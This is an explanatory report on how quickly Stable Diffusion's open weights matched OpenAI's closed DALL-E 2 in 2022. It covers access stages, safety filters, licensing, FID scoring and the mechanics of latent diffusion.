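# How quickly open text-to-image models matched closed ones in 2022

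## What do "open", "closed" and "matched" mean for an image model?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In April 2022 the American company OpenAI announced one, DALL-E 2, and kept it on its own servers. In July, TechRadar's *DALL-E enters beta and will invite a million new users* called it possibly "one of the most talked about AIs since HAL 9000", the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On 22 August Stability AI, a London startup, let anyone download another text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, for free.

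The two events are less than five months apart. Whether Stability AI had caught up by then depends on what "open" and "caught up" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

### What the models do

Given the prompt "A photo of a Corgi dog riding a bike in Times Square", an example from Google Research's *Imagen* page of May 2022, a text-to-image model returns an image that looks like a photograph. The model is a neural network, and training it produces a long list of numbers called weights. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) lists about a billion weights for Stable Diffusion and about 3.5 billion for DALL-E 2. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, and can also train it further on other pictures, without asking permission. Everyone else has to send prompts to someone who has the file.

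DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a real picture in small steps until nothing of the picture remains, and a network learns to estimate the added noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's estimate, hundreds or thousands of times in early versions, until an image remains. The prompt is an extra input that steers what the noise turns into. *Text-to-image Diffusion Models in Generative AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the models by where the diffusion happens. Imagen works directly on pixels; Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called latent diffusion; DALL-E 2 builds its pictures from the internal representations of CLIP, another OpenAI model.

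CLIP scores how well any picture fits any caption, but it does not generate pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. A batch of N pairs has N × N combinations of picture and caption, of which only N are genuine. Training raises the similarity of the genuine pairs, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and lowers the similarity of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion combinations per batch.

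OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights more than a year before DALL-E 2 appeared, so outsiders had a working model of the type DALL-E 2 uses.

### Degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. Five stages are enough for the models of 2022.

A developer may only announce a model, without giving outsiders any access to it. Google did this with Imagen, publishing a paper and sample images but saying it had "decided not to release code or a public demo". It cited the risk of misuse and problems with the training data, part of which came from a web-scraped collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. Solaiman points out that developers can choose which samples to show, so outsiders learn little from them about the model's typical output.

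OpenAI used a waitlist to limit access to DALL-E 2. It started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). In May it began to admit up to 1,000 people a week, as Jang announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The model stayed on OpenAI's machines, which let the company filter prompts and deactivate the accounts of people who broke the rules. It did both, and it also asked early users not to share photorealistic faces.

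Paid access comes next. In July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced the sale of credits at $15 for 115 prompts, on top of a free monthly allowance. In November, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) introduced an API, an interface that let outside developers build products that send prompts to DALL-E 2 and get pictures back. OpenAI still did not release the weights or remove the filters.

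A developer can also give the weights to researchers only. Stability AI announced this for Stable Diffusion on 10 August, for about 1,000 researchers according to the news site ActuIA. Under the terms of Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, researchers with permission downloaded the weights from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Such restrictions are weak because people who have the file can pass it on. Solaiman reports that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered a hosted version.

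Finally, a developer can publish the weights for everyone, as Stability AI did with its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The download included a classifier that screens out unwanted pictures, but users could adjust its settings. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory. In a blog post the following week, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) described it as similar to DALL-E except that "they released the whole thing".

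Stable Diffusion was not quite open by the stricter definitions. The table of access levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "fully open" for models whose weights, data and code are all available with no restrictions on use. Stable Diffusion's licence permitted commercial use but set conditions on legal and ethical conduct, which every later distributor had to pass on. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed definition of openness, and counts a release of weights alone as open.

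In this report, an open model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data is public. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights, even if the public can use the model through a website or an API. DALL-E 2 was therefore closed when it was announced and still closed when a million people had accounts. Some usage is finer (Lee and colleagues label DALL-E 2 "limited"), but the weights are what matter for how long a lead lasts, because a developer can switch off an API but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

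### Measuring quality

The standard yardstick was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced for an earlier family of image generators. It compares a large set of generated pictures (they used 50,000) with a large set of real ones. One runs both sets through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and keeps the numbers from a late layer, which describe each picture's visual features. The real set then has a mean feature vector m_w and a covariance matrix C_w, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The generated set has its own m and C. If one treats each set as a Gaussian cloud, the distance between the clouds is

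$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (Heusel and colleagues write the left side as a squared distance, d²; the number that people report as FID is this one.) The part before the plus sign is the squared distance between the two means, and it grows when the generated pictures are off on average, too blurry for instance. The trace term compares the spreads. With only one feature it shrinks to (σ − σ_w)², the squared difference between two standard deviations, so a generator that turned out the same flawless face every time would still score badly, because its σ would be close to zero. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

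To score a text-to-image model, developers usually generate a picture for each caption in MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs of common objects, and compute the FID against the dataset's own photographs. The result is a zero-shot MS-COCO FID if they did not train the model on that dataset. Training on MS-COCO pushes a model toward the look of its photographs, which improves the score. Google's table lists the two groups separately. LAFITE, a 2021 model that its developers trained on MS-COCO, has 8.12, and GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model of the same year without such training, has 12.24. Because of that difference in training, the two scores don't show which model is better.

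Even zero-shot FID scores don't measure whether images match their captions. A model that drew a kitchen when asked for a giraffe, and a giraffe when asked for a kitchen, could score just as well as one that followed its prompts, as long as the overall proportions were right. And because MS-COCO consists of photographs, the score is a poor guide to how well a model makes the oil paintings, logos and book illustrations that many users wanted.

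Heusel and colleagues claimed that FID agrees with human judgment. They added noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of celebrities, and mixed in unrelated pictures, and found that FID rose as the damage increased. This is decent evidence that FID catches gross faults, but much weaker evidence about which of two generators people would prefer when both avoid such faults, as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion do.

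Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, HEIM, for which crowdworkers rated pictures from 26 models on questions such as whether the image looked like a real photo. At least five workers rated each picture. The correlation between FID and the photorealism ratings was 0.59. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, FID accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings. CLIPScore, an automated measure that uses CLIP to judge the fit between picture and caption, had a weaker correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of that fit. Lee and colleagues summarise the results as win rates, meaning the chance that a model beats another model drawn at random on a given measure.

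Human ratings are also limited, because independent raters need pictures from the model. Lee and colleagues tested the models accessible to them in July 2023, and Imagen is not on their list. If a developer has only announced a model, the human ratings come from the developer.

### Three senses of "matched"

The claim that Stable Diffusion matched DALL-E 2 may mean that it used the same method. In that sense the claim is nearly trivial, because both are diffusion models and Stability AI's launch announcement credits insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen by name. A shared method is good evidence that the know-how had spread, but it is very little evidence about the pictures, since two teams can use the same method with different data and different amounts of computing power.

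They may instead mean that it reached the same measured quality, on FID or with human raters. That also depends on which open model is compared. Outsiders trained Stable Diffusion further, on photographs to make Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and on pictures from the commercial service Midjourney to make Openjourney, and HEIM scores these versions separately from the original. If one of them equals DALL-E 2 where the original fell short, an open model has matched DALL-E 2, but later and through other people's work.

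Or they may mean that it was as useful to the public, which depends a lot on who is using it. Someone with an old laptop and an invitation from OpenAI was better off with DALL-E 2. Someone who wanted to retrain the model on their own drawings, or run it all night without buying credits, needed the weights. So did anyone whose requests OpenAI's filters would have refused; Solaiman notes that downloadable models make it easier to disable safety controls.

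Imagen shows that a model can match another in some of these senses but not in others. It was a diffusion model like DALL-E 2. Google reported that it had a better FID and that raters preferred its images, but the public could not use it.

### Lag, lead and discontinuity

A lag is the time between the appearance of a closed model and that of an open model judged equal to it. A lag is only meaningful if both dates are stated, because each can be chosen in several ways. The start date could be when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, when it began charging for it, or when it dropped the waitlist in September 2022. The last choice makes the lag negative, because Stable Diffusion was already out. The end date could be when researchers got the open model's weights, when everyone did, or when an open model first matched the closed one on a particular test.

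The first developer's lead can be measured in time or in capability. The lead in time may be longer than the lag outsiders observe, since a developer can finish a model well before announcing it. The lead in capability is the difference in quality on a given date. If progress slows, this difference shrinks even if rivals remain six months behind.

A discontinuity, or sudden gain, is an improvement much larger than the earlier trend predicted. Public surprise at DALL-E 2 is poor evidence that it was one, because most people had not been following the trend. In Google's table, the FID scores of OpenAI's models (lower is better) fall from 17.89 for the first DALL-E to 12.24 for GLIDE and 10.39 for DALL-E 2. OpenAI dates the first DALL-E to December 2020 and GLIDE to November 2021, so the step to DALL-E 2 was about a third as large as the one before it and took about half as long, which does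 not look like a discontinuity. However, three scores are weak evidence of a trend, and FID does not measure much of what impressed people.

How long a lead lasts matters in the debate over AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A developer that got there first through a sudden gain might hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If rivals usually catch up within months, the leader would have only those months to achieve dominance. Dominating rivals that quickly is far more plausible in a "fast" (short) takeoff than in a "slow" (long) one.

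## Who could use which model, and when, in 2022?

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. About 400 people could use it at first, half of them OpenAI's own employees. Seven months later any developer could build it into an app, and in between Stability AI had let everyone download the weights of Stable Diffusion. Whoever wants to measure the lag has to pick a start and an end from dates like these:

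| Date | Model | Developer | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | DALL-E | OpenAI | Nobody outside; sample pictures only |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | OpenAI | Paper; OpenAI kept the full model |
| December 2021 | Latent diffusion | Researchers in Munich and at Runway | Paper, and a model that outsiders used |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | About 400 people |
| 18 May 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Up to 1,000 more people a week |
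| May 2022 | Imagen | Google | Nobody outside; paper and samples |
| June 2022 | Parti | Google | Nobody outside; paper and samples |
| June 2022 (viral) | DALL-E mini, later Craiyon | Independent developers | Everyone, through a web demo |
| July 2022 | Midjourney | Midjourney | Public beta on the company's servers |
| 20 July 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Paid beta; a million invitations |
| 10 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Weights for about 1,000 researchers |
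| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Weights for everyone |
| 28 September 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Anyone who signed up |
| 3 November 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Developers too, through an API |

Several of the OpenAI dates come from an archived copy of the timeline that OpenAI (2022) attached to its September announcement. The current version on OpenAI's website puts every entry before September 2022 one month earlier, with GLIDE in November 2021 and DALL-E 2 in March 2022. The current version must be wrong, because it lists the paid beta under June, while OpenAI's post announcing the beta is dated 20 July. The intervals are the same in both versions, with eleven months from DALL-E to GLIDE and four from GLIDE to DALL-E 2. The exact day for DALL-E 2 comes from the dateline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s DALL-E 2 image generator creates fantastic images from text-based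 descriptions* (2022).

### From DALL-E to DALL-E mini

The first DALL-E was a 12-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that generated pictures from captions. Outsiders saw only samples. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the company generated 512 pictures for each caption and displayed the 32 that CLIP ranked highest. OpenAI published CLIP the same month but did not release DALL-E. The public still had no access to it after DALL-E 2 appeared, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*.

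In December 2021 OpenAI published GLIDE, and Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and colleagues published the latent diffusion method, on which they later built Stable Diffusion. Stability AI afterwards called the group's latent diffusion model "widely used", so outsiders must have been able to run it.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* reports that, in the company's own comparison, evaluators preferred the model to its predecessor for photorealism 88.8% of the time. Few people had the access needed to check this. OpenAI's timeline mentions 200 "artists, researchers, and trusted users". Analytics India Magazine gives more detail, taken from the document on risks and limitations that OpenAI published with the model. The access list of up to 400 people included 200 employees, ten creatives, a few researchers (about 25, by subtraction) and 165 "company friends", meaning board members, some Microsoft employees, and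 friends and family of staff. These friends made up more than four in five of the 200 people who were not OpenAI employees.

Google announced Imagen in May and Parti in June but released neither. Even Google could not simply run OpenAI's models for comparison. In the Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) thank three OpenAI researchers for permission to use DALL-E 2 samples and for supplying GLIDE samples.

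Most other people made do with DALL-E mini, a much smaller imitation. Its pictures, such as Pikachu as a pug, spread across the internet in June, according to Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022). Tech Brew also dates the model's creation to that month, although a first version probably goes back to July 2021. By the time of the DALL-E 2 beta in July, TechRadar was crediting the model to "Craiyon", and in late August Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release* used Craiyon as its current name. DALL-E mini's popularity is good evidence that many people wanted a tool OpenAI was not giving them, but it doesn't show that outsiders had caught up, since TechRadar called the model a "small-scale knock-off".

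### Why OpenAI and Google held their models back

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI judged DALL-E 2 riskier than GLIDE because it was better. As the technology matures, they write, its images carry fewer signs that an AI made them, so people can mistake fakes for real photographs and dismiss real photographs as fakes. They add that the risk depends on the training data, the guardrails and who has access. If that is right, a developer can reduce the risk by limiting who can use the model.

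In February, two months before the announcement, OpenAI asked 23 external researchers to look for flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI said a limit of 400 users would let its staff review the pictures themselves and study misuse, Analytics India Magazine reports. The company conceded that an invitation-only preview was not inclusive and could favour certain groups, but it judged the restriction right on balance for a first phase.

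In the same risk document, OpenAI warned that even if the preview did no harm, demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in it. Withholding the weights does not prevent this, because rivals can learn from the paper and sample images that the technology is possible and roughly how to build it. Four months later, Stability AI named DALL-E 2 and Imagen among its influences.

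Google shared the worry about misuse, and Saharia and colleagues mention harassment and misinformation, but much of their explanation concerns the data. Imagen learned from about 860 million pairs of pictures and text, of which about 400 million came from the public LAION-400M collection, where auditors had found the pornography and slurs. In-house tests also showed that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was worse at drawing people than at drawing other things. Raters asked to choose the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph chose Imagen's 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% of the time once the researchers removed prompts that mentioned people. Saharia and colleagues concluded that Imagen was not suitable for public use for the time being, and promised to look for a way to let outsiders audit such models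 without giving everyone unrestricted access.

A developer worried about misuse can admit a few users, watch what they do, and adjust. Watching users does much less about what a model has absorbed from its training images, so a developer worried about that has to clean the data or withhold the model. OpenAI cleaned its data and admitted people gradually, while Google kept Imagen to itself. Both companies explained their decisions in terms of safety. They also had a commercial interest in keeping the weights, and OpenAI began selling access to DALL-E 2 in July. Their safety reasons may have been sincere, but the published explanations don't show how much each motive mattered.

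### What OpenAI restricted, and how it widened access

OpenAI's controls began with the training data. DALL-E 2 was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* says the company filtered out violent and sexual ones and gave some of the others more or less weight. A model trained on few pictures of something is worse at drawing it, whatever the prompt. According to Vox, removing sexual content also made the model draw fewer women in general.

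Software also rejected prompts and uploaded pictures that seemed to break the content policy, which barred violent, adult and political content, among other things. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for violations that the software missed.

OpenAI tightened its rules on faces as it gave more people access to DALL-E 2. During the preview, it relied partly on asking users not to share realistic faces. For the July beta, it made the system reject uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict celebrities and politicians, and it used further techniques to keep the model from reproducing real people's faces. It also changed how DALL-E 2 handles prompts such as "firefighter" that mention a person without specifying race or gender, so that the results would vary more. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* cites an internal evaluation in which users were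 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

By 18 May, six weeks into the preview, users had made over 3 million pictures. Jang reported that OpenAI's systems and users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations. Even if people had downloaded or shared every picture, there would have been at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations. The rate is low, but these users were an unusually well-behaved group, since most of the first ones had personal ties to OpenAI and all of them knew that the company was watching.

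OpenAI then admitted up to 1,000 people a week. In July it announced that it would invite a million people "over the coming weeks". Invited users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month. Each credit bought four pictures, and with a paid pack a picture cost about three cents. OpenAI had previously allowed only non-commercial use, but it now let users sell their pictures, including those they had made during the preview.

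On 28 September 2022 OpenAI removed the waitlist for DALL-E (Silicon Republic, *DALL-E is now available to everyone without a waitlist*, 2022). By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day with it. When OpenAI opened the API on 3 November, it reported 3 million people making 4 million pictures a day. Microsoft was adding DALL-E to a design app and its Bing search engine. OpenAI kept its filters on for all these users, including those who reached the model through another company's product.

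### Stable Diffusion's release in stages

Stability AI also limited access at first, letting more than 10,000 beta testers use a hosted version before it gave researchers the weights. It reported that the testers were making 1.7 million pictures a day, nearly as many as OpenAI reported for its 1.5 million users in late September. That is about 170 pictures per tester per day, compared with fewer than two per DALL-E user. The testers were presumably enthusiasts, and presumably had no credit limit.

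Researchers could apply for Stable Diffusion's weights from 10 August. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that they had received access the week before. The public release followed on 22 August, the date on a tweet by Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, shown in PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022). On the same day Stability AI opened DreamStudio, a website for people who did not want to run the model themselves, and there was a free demo on Hugging Face.

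The public got almost the same model as the researchers. Stability AI recommended version 1.4, which differed from the researchers' version 1.3 by "a few extra training steps". In the twelve days between the two releases, the company mainly settled a licence, with help from Hugging Face's legal and ethics staff, and added a classifier that screens out unwanted images. OpenAI had taken more than three months to go from its first preview to its beta. ActuIA reports that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before the public release on 22 August, so the decision to publish was partly about a model that was already circulating.

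### A licence without a switch

The terms are in *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) by CompVis, the earlier name of the university research group in Munich where Rombach worked. The licence grants everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and pass on the model free of charge, and the licensor claims no rights in the pictures it generates. An attachment lists prohibited uses, which include breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading verifiably false information to harm others, harassing anyone, giving medical advice, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The restrictions also cover modified versions.

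The Stable Diffusion licence's list of banned uses was narrower than OpenAI's content policy. It did not ban violent, adult or political pictures as such, or pictures of public figures. A friendly cartoon of a president, for example, was banned on DALL-E 2 but allowed under the Stable Diffusion licence. Some of what alarmed people about Stable Diffusion was therefore within the rules, and better enforcement would not have stopped it.

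Enforcement of the licence was weak. One clause reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. That may work for a hosted service, but it does very little about a file on someone's own computer, which runs without any connection to Stability AI. OpenAI could close an account the same day it found misuse, whereas the licensor would have to hear of the misuse, find out who was responsible and take legal action, and by then the pictures would exist.

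The licence still had some use. A company that wanted to build a product on Stable Diffusion had much more reason to respect the terms than an anonymous user did, because it was easier to identify and had more to lose.

### What people did with the weights

In the first week, outsiders built things that Stability AI had not yet offered. Willison collected examples on 29 August, including a web interface for running the model at home, a Photoshop plugin in development, and a rough 3D version of a clip from Disney's *Aladdin*, made by running the clip through the model frame by frame. Ben Firshman, a programmer, had published instructions for running the model on the graphics chip in Apple's M1 computers. On release day, Stability AI had recommended Nvidia chips and promised to support Apple's later.

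Willison's favourite technique was img2img. The user supplies a crude drawing along with the prompt, and the model starts from a noisy version of the drawing instead of from pure noise, so the result keeps the drawing's layout. One Reddit user turned a few flat shapes, like those drawn in Microsoft Paint, into a detailed city under a glass dome. Willison had tried to recreate his own photographs with DALL-E but never got the composition right using text alone. OpenAI was also adding features, such as outpainting in August, which extends a picture beyond its borders, but it had to build them itself and decide that each was safe.

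Other users fine-tuned the weights, which the licence explicitly permits, and produced Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and Openjourney in the months that followed. Nobody could do the same with DALL-E 2. Because people outside Stability AI kept improving Stable Diffusion after August, it is hard to say on which day "the open model" was finished.

Misuse started as early as the useful work did. ActuIA reports that people on the anonymous forum 4chan used the leaked model to make nude pictures of celebrities and pornographic scenes. While only researchers officially had the weights, people were already criticizing the model's ability to depict public figures, which DALL-E 2's filters blocked. ETCentric described the AI community as divided over the release.

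These reports show that people misused the model within days, but not how common the misuse was. OpenAI could publish a rate of violations because every DALL-E 2 picture passed through its servers, whereas nobody can count the pictures that people make on their own computers. Comparing OpenAI's 0.05% with the stories about 4chan therefore cannot show how much worse the open release was. A drawback of releasing the weights was that Stability AI could not monitor misuse and learn from it, as OpenAI said it was doing.

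### Did Stable Diffusion push OpenAI to open DALL-E 2?

OpenAI dropped the waitlist 37 days after Stable Diffusion became free to download. It said it could widen access because experience with real users had helped it improve its safety systems, with filters that were better at rejecting sexual and violent requests and new ways of detecting misuse. The timing could suggest a reaction to Stable Diffusion, but OpenAI did not mention any rival.

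A user called johnfn responded to OpenAI's announcement on the forum Hacker News by saying that DALL-E had "missed the boat". He thought it had no equal when it launched but had since lost out to Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. He was quite possibly right about DALL-E's position in the market, but he had no inside knowledge of why OpenAI acted when it did.

Stable Diffusion's release can't have prompted OpenAI to open the paid beta of DALL-E 2 on 20 July, because even researchers didn't get Stable Diffusion's weights until three weeks later. The beta also fits OpenAI's earlier plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI DALL-E puts the art in artificial intelligence*, which covered the April announcement, reported that OpenAI planned the official market launch for the summer. The beta took DALL-E 2 from thousands of users to more than a million, so most of the widening of access happened before Stable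 Diffusion was out. Any competitive pressure on OpenAI in July must have come from elsewhere, for instance from Midjourney or from the expectation of upcoming releases.

OpenAI was under some pressure from rivals even before the summer. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers were excited to get DALL-E 2 out because they saw that others "were catching up". He did not say who the others were. His remark is about the original announcement, so it doesn't settle what happened in September. But because it comes from inside OpenAI, it makes it harder to believe that rivals played no part in the company's later decisions.

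The release of Stable Diffusion may well have led OpenAI to end its waitlist some weeks earlier than planned, since a queue is harder to justify when the people in it can get something similar for free. OpenAI has not said so in any of its announcements, and the dates fit a planned rollout equally well. OpenAI was already testing the API with several customers by 28 September, and such a test takes some time to set up.

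## How did latent diffusion make a strong image model cheap to train and run?

By the end of August 2022, people were running Stable Diffusion on their home computers. A year earlier, training a good diffusion model took so much computing power that few research groups could do it, and the finished model was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computing power needed by running diffusion on compressed pictures. According to the paper, the strongest earlier diffusion models took 150 to 1,000 days to train on a single V100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, so a group with eight V100s would have needed between 19 days and four months. Generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on one A100, the V100's successor, or about 8.6 seconds per picture. These models drew objects from a fixed list of categories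 and could not follow a written prompt.

A diffusion model runs its network once per denoising step, which meant 25 to 1,000 runs per picture, and each run processes every pixel. Other researchers were already reducing the number of steps when Rombach and colleagues reduced the amount of data each step processes.

### Compressing the picture first

Most of the data in a digital photograph describes detail that nobody notices. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the exact shade of each blade of grass takes up far more storage than the fact that there is a dog. A diffusion model can give the fine detail less weight during training, but its network still has to compute on all the pixels. Rombach and colleagues therefore used a separate network, an autoencoder, to handle the fine detail, and left the diffusion model to learn what the picture shows.

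An autoencoder's encoder turns a picture x of height H and width W, with three colour values per pixel, into a smaller grid of numbers z, called the latent. Its decoder turns z back into a picture. The grid is smaller than the picture by a downsampling factor f on each side, so with f = 8 a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 positions. Each position holds a few numbers, called channels, which represent a patch of 8 × 8 pixels.

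Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together to reproduce photographs. Penalising only the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and the copy produces blurry copies, so they also compared the features that an image-recognition network finds in each. They trained another network to tell patches of the copies from patches of real photographs, which pushes the decoder toward realistic texture. A weak penalty kept the numbers in z from growing arbitrarily large. One autoencoder can serve many diffusion models, so it only needs to be trained once.

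The autoencoder's copies are imperfect, and Rombach and colleagues warned that this can limit tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. Stability AI later improved the autoencoder. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), which describes a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, reports that the same autoencoder design reproduced photographs better after training on batches of 256 images instead of 9.

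### Removing noise from the latent

The usual training of a diffusion model fits into one formula. Let x_t be a picture x mixed with random noise ε, where t is a random step between 1 and T (T was 1,000 for these models) and a higher t means more noise. The network ε_θ estimates ε from x_t and t. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the average squared error of that estimate:

$$L_{DM} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

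Latent diffusion does the same with the compressed picture. The encoder computes z from x, and the noise goes onto z:

$$L_{LDM} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here 𝓔(x) is the encoder's output. The autoencoder's weights stay fixed while the diffusion model trains. Rombach and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train both at once had to carefully balance accurate copies against good new pictures, and that training them separately avoids this problem.

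The network is a U-Net, a common design for diffusion models. It processes the grid at full size, then at half, a quarter and so on, before returning to full size through the same steps. The coarse levels can relate distant parts of the picture with little computation, and the fine levels handle local detail.

To make the model follow a prompt, a text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The U-Net then reads them through cross-attention layers, which compute

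$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The matrix Q comes from the picture and has one row per grid position, while K and V come from the text and have one row per word. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each word is to each position. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the rows, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives the average of the rows of V under those weights. With the prompt about a Corgi on a bike in Times Square, a position in the middle of the dog could draw mostly on "Corgi" and a position at the edge mostly on "Times Square". The model learns how to compute Q, K and V from captioned pictures, so nobody has to program which word belongs where.

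The model runs every denoising step on the small grid when it generates a picture, then runs the decoder once at the end to produce full-resolution pixels. A model without compression works at full resolution in every step.

### Guidance

A diffusion model that has learned from captions still tends to follow prompts loosely. Most text-to-image models of 2022 strengthened the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. During training, the developer deletes the caption from some of the examples, often 10% of them, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. When generating a picture, the model computes both estimates at each step and combines them. In the notation of Saharia and colleagues, where c is the prompt and w the guidance weight,

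$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c) = w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

This is the same as ε_θ(z_t) + w·(ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t)). The difference in brackets is how the prompt changes the estimate. With w = 1 the model uses the ordinary estimate with the prompt, and with w = 7.5 it multiplies that change by 7.5.

Guidance makes generated pictures more realistic but less varied. Rombach and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. They used precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall, roughly the share of the real pictures' variety that the model covers. A guidance weight of 1.5 raised precision from 0.71 to 0.87, lowered recall from 0.62 to 0.48, and improved the FID from 10.56 to 3.60. It also slowed the model from 0.7 to 0.4 pictures per second, because the second estimate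 takes time.

Higher guidance weights match the prompt still better but make colours garish and pictures unnatural. Saharia and colleagues traced this to strong guidance pushing the model's predicted pixel values outside the training data's range of −1 to 1 at each step, an error that later steps make worse. Cutting off the excess was not enough, since it left many pixels at the extremes. For Imagen, they instead scaled down the whole picture at each step according to the size of its largest predicted values, a method they called dynamic thresholding.

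The best guidance weight depends on whether the goal is a good FID or a good picture. Rombach and colleagues used a weight of 1.5 to compute the FID of their text-to-image model, but 10 for the sample pictures in the same paper. Less varied pictures get a worse FID, but someone who wants one good picture will hardly notice the lack of variety. Developers therefore often compute their published FID on pictures made with different settings from the ones users choose.

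### Why the saving is smaller than 48-fold

The first version of Stable Diffusion uses f = 8 and four latent channels. A 512 × 512 image with three colour channels has 786,432 numbers, and its 64 × 64 × 4 latent has 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. The model doesn't necessarily need 48 times less computing power, because the amount of work depends on what the network does with the numbers.

The first layer of the U-Net turns the three or four values at each position into hundreds, so the number of input channels hardly affects the amount of work. In their ImageNet experiments, Rombach and colleagues gave each network about 390 million weights, whatever the compression. The pixel network had six levels, from 256 × 256 down to 8 × 8, with 192 values per position at the top. The f = 8 network had only three levels, starting at 32 × 32, but was wider, with 256 values per position at the top and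 1,024 at the bottom. The work in a convolution, the basic operation of a U-Net, grows with the number of positions times the square of the width. By this measure, the f = 8 network does about 20 times less work across all its levels, although its input has 48 times fewer numbers.

Even 20 is too high, because both networks ran attention on 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 grids, so compression removed little or none of that work. The autoencoder also requires computation. Training one with f = 8 for ImageNet took the equivalent of 66 V100-days, and the encoder has to compress the full-resolution pictures during training.

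Rombach and colleagues compared a pixel-based model with latent ones at f = 4 on inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. A latent with f = 4 and three channels has one-sixteenth as many numbers as the picture. The latent models trained about three times as fast, and they generated images nearly four times as fast at 256 × 256 pixels and nearly five times as fast at 512 × 512. They also had much better FIDs after the same number of passes through the data.

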